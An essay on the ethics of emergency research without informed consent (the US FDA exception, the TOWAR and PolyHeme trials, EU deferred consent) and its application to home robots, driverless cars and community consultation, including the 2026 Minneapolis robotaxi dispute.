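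Until 1993, some US researchers enrolled such patients first and asked for permission later, a practice called *deferred consent*. Research of this kind then halted. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) explained that existing rules were making good emergency research difficult or impossible, so patients kept receiving treatments that nobody had properly tested. The agency responded with the *exception from informed consent*, which took effect in November 1996.

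Of about 90 comments on the proposal, 16 opposed it. Some critics compared it to the radiation experiments US researchers had carried out on people without their consent. Others pointed out that someone who dislikes the research has no way to avoid it. The FDA replied that people who can't decide for themselves are owed extra protection, and it encouraged researchers to find ways for people to refuse in advance, such as medical bracelets.

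### The conditions of the US exception

21 CFR 50.24 allows emergency research without informed consent if an institutional review board finds that the study meets every condition in the rule and a doctor who isn't taking part in the study agrees. The full text is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*.

1. The patients' lives are in danger, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and research is necessary to find out what works. Death need not be minutes away. Strokes and head injuries can qualify.
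2. Consent is not feasible. The patients are too ill to give it, treatment has to start before researchers can get consent from a legal representative, and there is no reasonable way to identify the patients beforehand.
3. Taking part offers the patients a prospect of direct benefit. Earlier studies, including animal studies, must support that hope, and the risks must be reasonable given the patients' condition and what is known about the standard and new treatments.
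4. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the exception. For example, using only patients who can consent might bias the results or delay them too long.
5. The researchers use scientific evidence to define the *therapeutic window*, the time within which the treatment can still work. They commit to trying to reach a representative in that time and, if feasible, asking for consent. They report these efforts to the board.
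6. The board approves a consent procedure and form for the cases where asking turns out to be possible.
7. If no representative is available, the researchers try to reach another family member, who may object. They must also consult the community, publish their plans and results, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data.
8. Afterwards, the patient learns about the study as soon as feasible and may leave it without penalty. If she still can't understand, the researchers tell a representative or relative. If she has died, they tell the family where they can.

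The third condition keeps researchers from endangering patients solely to benefit others. The FDA accepted that society gains from the research but said this was not the basis for the exception. Patients who get the standard treatment are no worse off than they would be without the study, and those who get the new treatment get a promising one.

One commenter objected that if taking part is good for patients, it seems wrong to leave out the unconscious ones just because researchers could find enough others who can consent. The FDA answered that nobody has a right to be in a trial, and that researchers should turn to people who can't consent only as a last resort. So a trial must offer these patients a prospect of benefit, but that alone doesn't justify enrolling them.

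People outside medicine seem to care about direct benefit too. In *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research*, a South African survey, 69 percent of respondents accepted enrolling patients without permission if the study offered those patients a direct benefit. Only 44 percent accepted it if the study could help others but not the patients enrolled. But 73 percent accepted it when the patient's condition was life-threatening and the research would help future patients with a similar condition. That question didn't include whether the patient would benefit, so some respondents may have assumed that the patient would.

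### One trial from start to finish

Injured people often bleed to death before they reach a hospital. TOWAR, a trial in the United States and Canada, tested whether helicopter crews should give them whole blood or its separated components, such as red cells and plasma. Sperry and Guyette (2026), who helped lead it, report the results in *Prehospital Resuscitation with Type O Whole Blood for Trauma and Hemorrhage*. Earlier observational studies had linked whole blood with better outcomes, so patients had a prospect of benefit.

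The FDA, the US Defense Department and the University of Pittsburgh approved the trial, and the university's review board granted the exception. The approval process included consulting the community and informing the public. Anyone who wanted to stay out of the trial could wear a bracelet, and patients or relatives at the scene could object.

Enrolment in the trial began in May 2022, according to Guyette's slides, *TOWAR*. The researchers assigned 44 air bases to give whole blood in two months out of every three and blood components in the other. A patient's treatment therefore depended on which base's crew picked her up, and when. Crews enrolled 1,020 people with dangerously low blood pressure, and one person was left out because of an objection before reaching hospital. Researchers then told patients or their representatives about the trial as soon as they could and asked for consent to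 continue. The main analysis excludes 27 patients because of withdrawals, but the tables describing who was enrolled include them.

Enrolment ended in June 2025. In the whole-blood group, 25.9 percent of patients died within 30 days, compared with 20.5 percent in the component group. The difference could be due to chance, but whole blood clearly did not show the large benefit the researchers had hoped for. The University of Pittsburgh's *Whole Blood and Components Equally Effective in Prehospital Trauma Care* is a little too reassuring, because the results are compatible with anything from 13 percent lower odds of death with whole blood to 76 percent higher odds.

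The trial may well have met the third condition anyway, because a prospect of benefit has to be judged on the evidence available beforehand. But anyone who invokes the exception should remember that promising treatments often turn out not to help.

### The PolyHeme dispute

PolyHeme was a blood substitute made by Northfield Laboratories. In a trial that began in the early 2000s, ambulance crews gave bleeding patients either PolyHeme or salt water, without consent. At the hospital, researchers tried to get consent. If they couldn't and nobody withdrew the patient, the study continued. Patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it instead of blood for up to 12 hours.

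The ethicists Kipnis, King and Nelson objected in an open letter, which Grassley (2006), then chairman of the US Senate's finance committee, forwarded to the FDA. They accepted the ambulance stage because ambulances carried no blood, salt water can't replace it, and many patients were dying on the way to the hospital. But the hospital had blood, the standard treatment, so they argued that the first condition no longer held there and that the researchers needed consent to withhold it.

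Mark Cichon, one of the study's investigators, replied that a patient's mental state might still make consent impossible in hospital (American Medical News, 2004). That is true, but it only shows that the trial met part of the second condition. A patient who can't consent should get the satisfactory treatment if there is one.

A better defence is that blood was unsatisfactory. Doctors suspected that transfusions contributed to organ failure, and PolyHeme seemed to avoid that problem. The critics accepted that nobody knew which was better and that a trial was reasonable, but only with consenting patients. If "unsatisfactory" covers any treatment that might be improved on, the exception is no longer narrow, because it applies to nearly all of medicine.

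They seem right about PolyHeme, but they opposed using the exception for any trial that compares a new treatment with an established one. That rule would also exclude TOWAR, since helicopters could already carry blood components. The important difference is what patients might lose. TOWAR compared two kinds of transfusion that some crews were already using, whereas the PolyHeme trial could withhold blood from someone a short distance from the blood bank.

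Kipnis, King and Nelson also wondered why the hospital stage lasted 12 hours, since few city ambulances take that long. They suspected it imitated the wait of a wounded soldier far from a field hospital. If so, patients in American cities faced extra risk for the benefit of people elsewhere, which the direct-benefit condition is supposed to prevent.

Review boards disagreed about the protocol. Northfield said in November 2004 that the FDA and 16 institutions' boards had approved it. By March 2006, boards in 18 states had approved it and others had refused, some for the same reason the critics gave. The rule requires a sponsor to report such refusals to the FDA and to other boards considering the study, but the critics could not confirm that anyone had formally reported the problem to the FDA. Agres's *FDA Reviewing Informed Consent Rules* reports that the agency later reviewed its guidance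 on the exception and planned a public hearing.

### Asking for consent afterwards

The European Union still allows a form of deferred consent. Its 2014 clinical trials regulation lets researchers enrol a patient in a trial during a sudden emergency and ask her or her representative for consent afterwards. If the representative consents first, the researchers must also ask the patient once she is able to decide.

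Some of the EU rule's requirements resemble the American ones. The patient must stand to benefit directly, and there must be no time to get a representative's consent. The EU rule is broader because it also covers sudden conditions that are serious but not life-threatening. It is stricter about danger, because the trial may add only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. The researcher must also certify that she knows of no earlier objection by the patient. The article on emergencies does not require community consultation.

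The FDA had rejected deferred consent because nobody can consent to a treatment after losing the chance to prevent it. "Consent" does seem to be the wrong word for agreement given afterward, but the two systems differ less in practice than the FDA's objection suggests. TOWAR also asked for consent to continue, and in both systems the answer can affect only what happens next.

Asking for consent afterwards is often impossible because the patient has died. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk et al., 2026) followed up a Dutch trial of a machine that circulates and oxygenates the blood of people whose hearts have stopped. Of the 88 patients at the seven hospitals in the follow-up, 57 died before anyone could give this deferred consent. Dutch law waives consent in such cases, partly because leaving out the patients who died would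 distort the results.

### How patients and families judged it

People who have been through such trials mostly approve. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, telephoned 93 patients and relatives from PAMPer, an earlier helicopter trial in which giving plasma cut deaths by 9.8 percentage points. Of these, 90 percent were glad about the enrolment and 88 percent agreed with enrolment without consent in their own case. Support is lower among the public. Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, found that 73 percent of people surveyed before such trials would accept their own enrolment, and 58 percent approved of the exception from consent in principle.

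The interviews probably overstate the approval. They covered only 70 of the 169 patients enrolled in Pittsburgh, and only nine interviewees were relatives of someone who had died. Seven people declined because the death was too painful to discuss. The researchers had also helped run the original trial. In the Dutch follow-up, 26 of 32 respondents supported enrolment without prior consent, but its researchers could approach only 8 of the 57 families in which nobody had consented.

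Support also depended on how the trial turned out. When Campwala and colleagues asked people to imagine that the plasma had made no difference or done harm, support for their own enrolment without consent fell from 88 to 80 percent, and support for the exception in the trial as a whole fell from 82 to 72 percent. The people who approve a trial don't know its result yet, so they shouldn't count on the higher support that follows a success.

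Some respondents may not have realized what they were approving. About 80 percent thought that doctors who do research care only about what is best for each patient. Yet only 43 percent agreed with assigning treatments by chance, even after hearing that the trial had succeeded. Almost half didn't remember the enrolment.

The opt-out worked worst, because none of the 93 people interviewed had known about the bracelets. Eight said they would have used one. If that share were typical, about 88 of TOWAR's 1,020 patients would have preferred to stay out. Not wearing a bracelet can't count as agreement if people didn't know the bracelets existed.

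Averages can also obscure differences between communities. In its comment on the proposed rule, the Indian Health Service told the FDA that many minority and poor communities distrust research more than the white middle class does, so waiving consent there would enrol more people against their will. The FDA agreed that it would be wrong to waive consent where people would refuse if asked.

### A test for machines

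Although a robot that rescues its owner is more like a surgeon than a researcher, the stricter research conditions are the better model until the robot has a good record. A new robot's skill at rescue is unproven, its designers decided what it would do long before they knew whom it would affect, and they will learn from each attempt.

For a machine, the conditions become these. Someone faces death or serious injury, and no safer response is good enough. Nobody entitled to decide can answer in the time available, and the designers could not have asked earlier. There is evidence from tests that the action works. Finally, everyone whom the action exposes to more than everyday danger must stand to gain from it. Using risk shares, that means

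R(i, act) < R(i, wait)

for each such person *i*. "Wait" stands for the best response that puts nobody in new danger, such as calling an ambulance and staying with her.

The comparison is made person by person, so one person's gain can't make up for another's loss, as it can under a rule that minimizes the total.

### A robot and its collapsed owner

Suppose the grandmother is alone and collapses, and the robot can do chest compressions. If her heart has stopped, she has a 95 percent chance of dying if the robot only calls an ambulance and an 85 percent chance if it also does compressions. Compressions have a 40 percent chance of breaking her ribs. With a score of 1,000 for death and 20 for broken ribs, her risk shares are as follows (all these numbers are invented):

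| | Only call an ambulance | Call and do compressions |
|---|---|---|
| Her heart has stopped | 950 | 858 |
| She has only fainted | 0 | 8 |

If the robot has correctly detected that her heart has stopped, it easily passes the direct-benefit test, because the person it may hurt is also the person it is trying to save.

The robot usually won't be certain that her heart has stopped. With these numbers, compressions lower her expected harm whenever the chance of cardiac arrest is above 8 percent. If the robot acted in 100 collapses where the chance was 10 percent, it would save about one life and break the ribs of about 36 people who had only fainted. Given what the robot knew at the time, compressions slightly improved each of these people's prospects, but few of them would approve afterwards.

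So the robot should first call her name and touch her shoulder, which takes a few seconds. This may rouse her if she has fainted, and it gives her a chance to refuse if she can answer. If she tells the robot to stop, it has to stop.

The test also applies to anyone else in the house. Suppose the toddler is playing in the hall when the robot has to fetch a defibrillator from the far end. He gains nothing from the robot's speed. Rolling past him a little faster than usual, at a safe distance, is an everyday risk that needs only a good reason, which the emergency clearly provides. Speeding past close enough to knock him over fails the test, even though his grandmother is dying, so the robot has to slow down or go round him.

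### A car and a pedestrian

Suppose a truck crosses into the path of a driverless car. The car can brake in its lane or swerve onto the pavement, where a woman is walking. The numbers are again invented.

| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's chance of dying | 50% | 1% |
| Pedestrian's chance of dying | 0% | 10% |
| Deaths in 100 such emergencies | 50 | 11 |

Swerving fails because it raises the pedestrian's risk from zero to 10 percent without benefiting her. This is so even though the danger is real, there is no time to ask, and swerving saves many lives if the figures are right.

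She probably rides in cars herself, so she may benefit from living under a general rule that allows the swerve, but she doesn't benefit from this swerve. The FDA refused to count benefits to the community as a basis for the exception, and the possible benefit to soldiers couldn't justify giving PolyHeme to patients in a city hospital. The company also can't presume that she would accept a one-in-ten chance of death for a stranger in a taxi.

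The swerve might still be justified, but the argument would have to be that it prevents much more harm than it causes. The law's defence of necessity works in a similar way, although, as with the ethical knob, it is harder to invoke for a choice that someone programmed in advance. At a minimum, the argument needs the following to be true:

- No option would endanger the pedestrian less at an acceptable cost to the passenger, such as steering into a hedge.
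- The car did not bring about the emergency by driving too fast or too close.
- The harm prevented is far greater than the harm imposed.
- A public authority set the rule openly, instead of a company whose customers are all inside the car.
- The rule works in both directions, so the car would also endanger its passenger to save a pedestrian.
- The company compensates anyone the car injures, without making her prove that it was at fault.

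Even then, 10 percent seems too high. Over 100 such emergencies, the rule would save 49 passengers and kill 10 pedestrians on the pavement. People who only walk would have no reason to accept it. The German ethics commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people also counts against it. But if the pedestrian's risk were 1 in 10,000, it would be hard to insist that the passenger face a 50 percent chance of death to spare her that risk. Nobody has a convincing figure for the highest acceptable risk, which is a good reason to set the limit publicly.

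The direct-benefit test can also fail when a car protects someone outside. Suppose a cyclist lies unconscious in the road, and the car can shield her from traffic by stopping just behind her. The cyclist may benefit even though a collision could push the car into her. The passenger takes on extra danger for no benefit, so the car would need her agreement. There is no time to ask her then, but the company could have asked when she booked the ride.

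### Emergencies the designer could have foreseen

The FDA treated this possibility as a limit on the exception. If researchers can reasonably identify the people likely to need the treatment, they must ask them beforehand and may enrol only those who agree. Its examples include patients about to have surgery with a known severe complication or take a drug with a known serious side effect. The case for asking weakens as the complication becomes rarer and the people at risk become harder to find.

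A home robot's owner is easy to find before an emergency. The company knows her address and, if she is elderly and has poor balance, can guess that she may collapse one day. During setup, it should ask whom the robot should call and whether she wants chest compressions, since she may have a do-not-resuscitate order. If the company never asks, and the robot breaks her ribs reviving her against her written wishes, lack of time doesn't excuse the company, because it had months to ask her.

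Her answer at setup will be imperfect, since few people can picture their own collapse in advance. One commenter raised the same worry with the FDA about advance consent to research. It is still worth asking her at setup, then asking again every year and after an illness so she can revise her answer.

A taxi company can't know in advance which pedestrian will step out from behind a parked car, but it can foresee that some will. If its taxi passes a row of parked cars at 50 km/h and then has to choose between a child and a cyclist, the company largely caused the lack of time, since the taxi might have been able to stop at 25 km/h. Anyone judging the case should look at the whole approach to the parked cars as well as the last second.

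### Skipping the question

The other way to abuse the exception is to skip the consent step and claim there was no time. In *Ethical Challenges with EFIC Studies* (Kusterbeck, 2026), the emergency physician Jay Brenner warns about researchers who cut corners to avoid the work of obtaining consent. Good practice is to ask whenever possible. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for a Multicenter Randomized Trial* comparing the drugs ketamine and etomidate in patients who need a breathing tube has staff seek written consent first whenever feasible and use the exception only for the remaining patients.

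Machines make this excuse especially tempting. A robot can decide in a tenth of a second, and by that standard there is never time to ask anyone. The therapeutic window is a better measure, because it depends on the patient and not on how fast her rescuer thinks:

time to ask = time until waiting does harm − time the action takes

Suppose the grandmother has fallen and is unconscious but breathing steadily. Lifting her into bed takes two minutes and could worsen a neck injury, while lying on the floor for 20 minutes will do her little harm. The robot therefore has 18 minutes to call an ambulance and her son. If it lifts her after three seconds, it fails the test, even though she could not have consented. If her heart has stopped, the robot has almost no time by the same formula, and it should start compressions while it calls.

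If the son answers, he may be too upset to take in much. In such moments, the FDA advises giving whatever basic information there is time for and respecting an objection. The robot could tell him what it is about to do and the main danger, and hold off if he objects. But he shouldn't be able to stop compressions that his mother asked for when she set up the robot, since her decision comes first.

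Researchers must tell the review board about their attempts to reach representatives. A robot should also record when it noticed the collapse, whom it tried to reach, how long it waited and when it acted. Someone outside the company should read those records. If they show that a product never has time to ask in an emergency, it probably has a design fault.

A company might also want to learn from real emergencies, for instance by having half its robots lift people one way and half another. That is research, and an owner's agreement to be rescued doesn't cover it. The company could first compare the two methods on volunteers lying on a floor, so it would struggle to show that it needs to test them on people who can't consent.

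### Telling people afterwards

Once the grandmother has recovered, the operator should tell her what the robot did, why, and what else it could have done. She can then forbid compressions in future or send the robot back. One explanation may not be enough. In the Dutch study, several relatives said that grief had kept them from taking in what the staff told them, and some valued a longer conversation months later.

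She should also have a say over the robot's recordings. The FDA doesn't let patients remove data that researchers have already collected, because regulators need all of it to judge whether a product is safe. The EU rule gives patients a right to object to the use of their data. In *INCEPT*, the protocol for a current intensive care trial, researchers ask patients who withdraw for permission to keep recording their data. A reasonable compromise is to keep the record of timing, force and injuries, which might reveal a dangerous fault, and let her delete the video.

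The pedestrian is harder to inform. If the car swerves and misses her, she may think a person was driving badly, and the company may not know who she is. The company should still report the swerve and the risk it imposed on her to the road-safety authority, because she is unlikely to complain if she doesn't know that a machine made the decision.

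## Consulting the community before the system runs

A self-driving taxi company can ask people in a neighbourhood what they think months before its first taxi arrives, although it can't ask a pedestrian for permission just before a crash. American emergency researchers already do something similar, because the rule that lets them enrol unconscious patients also requires them to consult the communities those patients will come from. Much of their method would work for AI systems, but their results are easy to overstate.

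### How emergency researchers do it

The first step is to decide who the community is. Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, point out that the US rule defines the community both by the place where the study will run and by the condition that makes people eligible. For a trial of a stroke drug in Denver, researchers should talk to people who live in Denver and to people who have had strokes or are likely to. A driverless taxi service also needs both definitions, because the people a taxi is most likely to hit may include not only residents but also a cyclist who lives ten miles away and rides through every morning.

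Next, the researchers choose their methods. Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice*, describe how this worked for the RSI trial mentioned earlier, which compared the sedatives ketamine and etomidate. The trial enrolled 2,365 patients at six US hospitals. Each hospital had to use at least four methods, two compulsory and the others chosen from a list.

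Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms. They also invited more than 200 local groups to take part in meetings. Nine town halls drew 156 people in total, and nine "studios" drew 82. In a studio, a small panel of people with firsthand experience of the illness advises the researchers on one part of the study.

A survey can show how common an opinion is, while a studio is better for finding problems the researchers have missed. At a studio for Black and African American participants, people raised a concern that a questionnaire would probably not have revealed. They said that researchers would have to work deliberately to build trust, given the history of research misconduct in their communities.

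Researchers also have to tell people about the study and its risks. Lewis and colleagues call this *public disclosure*. It mostly goes one way and aims to reach as many people as possible, whereas consultation is a conversation with a smaller number. The trial used social media adverts to tell people that it would enrol patients without their consent and to give them a way to request an opt-out bracelet. The adverts had 1.2 million views, but at the five hospitals that reported clicks, only about 1.4 percent of views led to a click, and a single hospital accounted for three quarters of the clicks. The view count is therefore weak evidence that people knew about the trial or the bracelets.

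The researchers then record objections and decide what to change. In the RSI trial, staff transcribed the meetings and reported the feedback to the review boards. They revised documents for patients and changed how they explained the trial to families and how they trained the staff who would approach them. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't track the changes as they made them, so they can't say how many came from the community. A list of those changes would have been the best evidence that the consultation made a difference.

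Finally, the researchers report back. People at the town halls wanted the researchers to tell patients promptly that they were in the trial. One participant asked for results that show how the drugs affect African Americans. The trial also gave six patients full votes on its steering committee, which the rule does not require.

The consultation and publicity cost about $18,800 and took 139 hours of staff time per hospital, not counting the central team's work. Earlier trials had reported total costs of $50,000 to $60,000 per site. The cost was lower partly because the RSI trial compared two familiar drugs, and the FDA accepts less extensive consultation in such cases. A company with a new kind of robot could not save money on the same grounds.

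### What the percentages hide

In the RSI survey, about 96 percent of people agreed that the trial was important, and 92 percent either agreed with running it without informed consent or were indifferent. Lewis and colleagues don't report agreement and indifference separately. The 92 percent could be 85 percent who agreed and 7 percent who were indifferent, which would be strong support, or 40 percent who agreed and 52 percent who were indifferent, in which case most people had not endorsed it.

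Adding indifferent answers to approving ones is a reasonable way to count the people who don't object, but it overstates how many approve. People may also choose the indifferent answer for several reasons. A man whose wife is in intensive care, for example, may tick the middle box because he wants to finish the survey.

The other 8 percent are about 63 of the people surveyed. If the same share applied to the trial's patients, about 190 of them would not have accepted enrolment without consent, though some of them will have been able to refuse. The 96 percent figure doesn't change this, because a person can think a trial is important and still not want to be in it.

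*Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial of the PulsePoint mobile application* (Brooks, Tallon and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures from an earlier consultation. PulsePoint is a phone app that alerts volunteers within about 400 metres when someone's heart seems to have stopped in a public place. In the trial, a computer randomly selects which emergency calls trigger an alert, and nobody asks the patients for consent.

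The researchers surveyed people in Columbus, Ohio, and in British Columbia in 2019:

| Survey | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online, Columbus | 187 | 95% "very comfortable" to "neutral" |
| Telephone, Columbus | 70 | 99% "very comfortable", "comfortable" or "neutral" |
| Telephone, British Columbia | 30 | 97% comfortable |

"Neutral" raises the same difficulty as "indifferent". Fewer than 4 percent of the online respondents expressed concerns about the lack of consent, which is a more useful figure because it counts the worried people directly.

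The British Columbia survey is too small to show much. Of its 30 respondents, 29 (97 percent) were comfortable and one was not. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, the result would be compatible with about 17 percent of the province being uncomfortable, or nearly a million of its 5.7 million residents.

### Consultation when nobody is unconscious

Most people near a driverless taxi are able to consent, but there are too many for the company to ask each one. Some medical research has a similar problem. Outside emergencies, US rules let researchers proceed without consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. Those rules don't require researchers to consult the community.

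Largent and colleagues propose that researchers should normally consult anyway, early enough that they could still change the study or decide to ask for consent after all. The TiME dialysis trial shows why. Some clinics gave new patients sessions of at least 4.25 hours, while sessions at the comparison clinics had no set length and had averaged about 3.5 hours in the past. The researchers had to stop the trial early because too few patients had the longer sessions. They thought this was mainly because patients didn't want to stay longer than others at the same clinic. They later noted that more consultation might have led to a better design.

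Researchers who ask for consent can tell from a high refusal rate that something is wrong. Those who don't ask need another way to find out. So does a taxi company, because its accident figures won't include a cyclist who starts avoiding a street to keep away from its cars.

Largent and colleagues argue against consulting only when a study looks troubling, because researchers often can't tell in advance what will trouble people. TiME supports their argument. They answer the complaint that consultation is expensive by saying that a good conversation with a few people can be worth more than a broad survey, and that the effort should depend on how much the study affects people's care.

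They have more difficulty with the objection that some researchers will consult only for show. They answer that a few bad actors are no reason to give up a valuable practice. That is true, but it doesn't help a resident who wants to know whether a company is listening. The company could help her by publishing, before it consults anyone, which answers would make it change or cancel the service.

Largent and colleagues also concede that consultation can't solve every problem. Researchers may design a study in a way that makes consent impracticable, and community members are unlikely to notice. Similarly, a taxi company could insist that its test needs a crowded street, and an outside engineer is better placed than residents to challenge that claim.

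### The resident who still objects

The remaining objection is that some of the people consulted will oppose any study done without consent. Largent and colleagues reply that consultation doesn't give people a veto or the power to consent for others. Both points also apply to consulting people about an AI system that distributes risk on the street.

Suppose 92 of 100 residents accept a driverless taxi service, but a woman who cycles to work does not. She never chose the 92 to speak for her, and they won't bear the risk she faces on her bicycle. Their approval is evidence that the service is reasonable, which makes it easier to justify running it despite her objection. But she still hasn't consented, so the company owes her an answer to that objection.

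In a hospital trial, someone who opts out gets the usual treatment. A street often has no equivalent, because the taxi and the cyclist have to share it. In a similar study that Largent and colleagues discuss, researchers assigned an intensive care unit to one of two night-staffing arrangements for a week at a time. The researchers could tell a patient about the study, but they couldn't give her different staff from everyone else on the ward.

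If a company's taxis can safely keep further away from people, they should do so for everyone. The company could instead offer objectors a phone signal that tells the taxis to leave more room, but people who want nothing to do with the service would then have to carry its transmitter and let it track them. Children without phones would get less room.

Letting each resident close her own street would not work either. If 8 percent of adults object, independently of one another, the chance that a street with 30 adults has no objector is 0.92³⁰, or about 8 percent. About 92 percent of such streets would close, and the taxis would crowd into the rest.

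Some narrower opt-outs are practical. A resident could ask the company to delete recordings of her, or to stop its taxis waiting outside her house. A neighbourhood could keep experimental software off its streets, or exclude taxis from the road by the school when children are arriving. These options don't remove residents from the risk altogether, so the company shouldn't describe them as full opt-outs.

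### Safety and jobs in Minneapolis

Waymo began testing in Minneapolis in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, each with a person in the driver's seat (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). Four elected council members then proposed requiring every driverless taxi to carry a human monitor, a licensed driver who earned at least the minimum wage and could immediately take over the steering, brakes and accelerator. No other US city had proposed such a rule.

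The council held a public hearing on 22 September 2026. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports that several Uber and Lyft drivers feared losing their jobs. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, said that human drivers sometimes cancel his rides suddenly, and he wondered if his disability was the reason. A Tesla owner said her car had once steered itself toward a 15-foot ditch at some roadworks.

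The council adopted the rule by 7 votes to 6 on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day, according to Mill City Hall's *Waymo, Big Tech and Democracy* (2026), the notes to a local politics podcast. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reported that Frey's spokesperson had called the rule "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to take the decision away from the city. On 15 October, supporters got seven of the nine votes they needed to override the veto, but they plan to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

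MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) shows that the sponsors had always given two reasons for the rule, safety and jobs. The two reasons are separate. If the cars turned out to be safer without a monitor, the safety argument would disappear, but the drivers would still lose their work. Guaranteeing the drivers' incomes would answer the argument about jobs but leave pedestrians in as much danger as before.

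The evidence on safety is mixed. Rogelberg cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's vehicles are involved in fewer crashes than cars driven by people. Waymo also pointed out that nearly 500 people died on Minnesota's roads in 2024, which shows how dangerous human driving is but not how many of those deaths Waymo would have prevented. But in other cities, Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency crews, and the company is still testing them in Minnesota's winter weather.

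A monitor could drive a stranded car out of a fire engine's path. But monitors might not prevent many crashes, because a person who has watched a car drive well for hours may not react in time when it drives badly. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had someone behind the wheel. If safety were the only aim, the council could require monitors until the cars met a published standard on local streets.

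The minimum wage clause, by contrast, mainly protects workers. Mill City Hall quotes an estimate by North Star Policy Action, a union-backed think tank, that about 12,000 Minnesotans drive for such services and earn a total of $209 million a year. Losing that income would be a serious harm, but it doesn't belong in anyone's risk share, because the drivers would lose it even if the cars never hit anybody. The city could address it directly, for instance by charging a fee on each driverless ride to fund drivers' retraining. Council member Palmisano, who voted against the rule, said it felt "more like saving a particular job" than regulating the cars for the whole city.

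Access to transport is a third issue. The president of the National Federation of the Blind of Minnesota told the council that driverless cars could help people whom human drivers refuse because they have guide dogs. A monitor would make each ride more expensive, including for blind passengers.

One weakness of the hearing as a consultation was that people had to comment before the council had received a staff report on safety and job losses. Council member Elizabeth Shaffer complained that the sponsors had refused to wait for it. The sponsors answered that the rule would not take effect until October 2027, which left time to adjust it. But residents could have given more useful comments if they had seen the evidence first.

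The other weakness is that a hearing attracts people with a strong interest. Most of the reported testimony came from people who drive for a living or might want to ride in the cars. The national poll that Rogelberg cites doesn't make up for this. It found that 71 percent of Americans would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, but they can avoid this by taking another taxi. Cyclists need to be asked how they feel about riding next to self-driving cars.

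### Who has the power to decide

It isn't clear that Minneapolis could have enforced its rule. Minnesota has no specific law on driverless cars. Some council members think this makes the cars legal, while state senator Scott Dibble told MPR News he thinks it means they can't operate. Brad Tabke, who co-chairs the state House transport committee, takes a similar view, according to CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain* (2026). A bill to allow the cars failed that year. In a March letter to legislators, the City of Minneapolis (2026) had opposed a section of one bill that would have stopped all cities from regulating driverless cars.

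The neighbouring city of St. Paul has started more slowly. Its council asked the planning commission to study the cars and suggest rules on safety, data sharing and protection for workers. The study gives residents a chance to see some evidence before anyone asks them to take a position.

In California the law is clearer, and it gives cities much less power. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may put driverless cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In 2023, the commission let two companies expand their paid service in San Francisco over city officials' objections.

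San Diego's council can ask for changes but can't make the state agree. It called for more safeguards in September 2026, after reports of driverless taxis impeding emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In November, local transport officials asked for more control over how the cars operate, after an incident at a trolley station and a ban on Waymo's cars using California freeways (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

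A good argument for state control is that a taxi may cross several cities in one trip and can't easily follow different driving rules in each. But San Diego officials know more than the state about the city's trolley stations and fire station exits. A sensible division would let the state decide whether a car is safe enough to drive and let the city restrict it at particular places and times. Currently, a city that consults its residents should tell them at the start that it can't refuse the service.

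### Letting people try the machine first

People who have never encountered a driverless car have to imagine what it would be like. The British government tried to get better-informed opinions in a public study called the Great Self-Driving Exploration, which combined workshops with a chance to experience self-driving vehicles. Participants generally became more comfortable with the technology as they learned about it, though they still had concerns about safety and responsibility.

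People may become more comfortable because they have corrected a mistaken fear, because the organizers gave them favourable information, or because the demonstration went well, as most do. Riding in a vehicle also teaches people little about what it is like to be near one. Organizers who want a cyclist's opinion should let the vehicle pass her on a closed road and show her how it behaves when something goes wrong.

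### A consultation plan for one neighbourhood

Suppose a company wants to run 20 delivery robots on the pavements of a neighbourhood with 6,000 adults (the numbers in this plan are again invented). It begins consulting the community six months before the launch, while it can still change the robots' speed, routes and hours.

| Group | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Adult residents, chosen at random | 400 | Doorstep survey |
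| Wheelchair users | 20 | A walk along the routes with a robot |
| Blind and partially sighted people | 20 | A walk along the routes with a robot |
| Parents and children at the local school | 40 | Meetings at the school |
| People who regularly pass through | 100 | Short survey on the street |
| Street cleaners, postal workers and emergency crews | 15 | Interviews |
| Couriers who may lose work | 20 | A separate meeting about jobs |

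The random sample is large enough to estimate residents' opinions to within about 5 percentage points. In the RSI trial, each survey took about 15 minutes of staff time, so 400 surveys would take about 100 hours, plus time to walk between doors.

The survey can't replace the smaller groups. If a problem affects a share *q* of a group and the company talks to *n* of its members, the chance that at least one of them has the problem is

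1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose one resident in 100 uses a wheelchair, and the robots would block the way for one in ten wheelchair users. The survey would include about four wheelchair users, which gives only a 34 percent chance of reaching someone with the problem. If it included 20, the chance would be 88 percent.

Before answering, everyone gets a page that explains how heavy and fast the robots are, how many injuries the company expects in each group, what the robots record and what happens when one gets stuck. It also says which parts of the plan can still change. The company then asks:

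1. Do you approve of the service, not mind it or object to it, or don't you know?
2. Would your answer be different if a robot passed your door ten times a day?
3. Where, or at what times, could a robot endanger you or block your way?
4. Is your main concern safety, access, privacy, jobs or something else?
5. What change would make the service acceptable to you?

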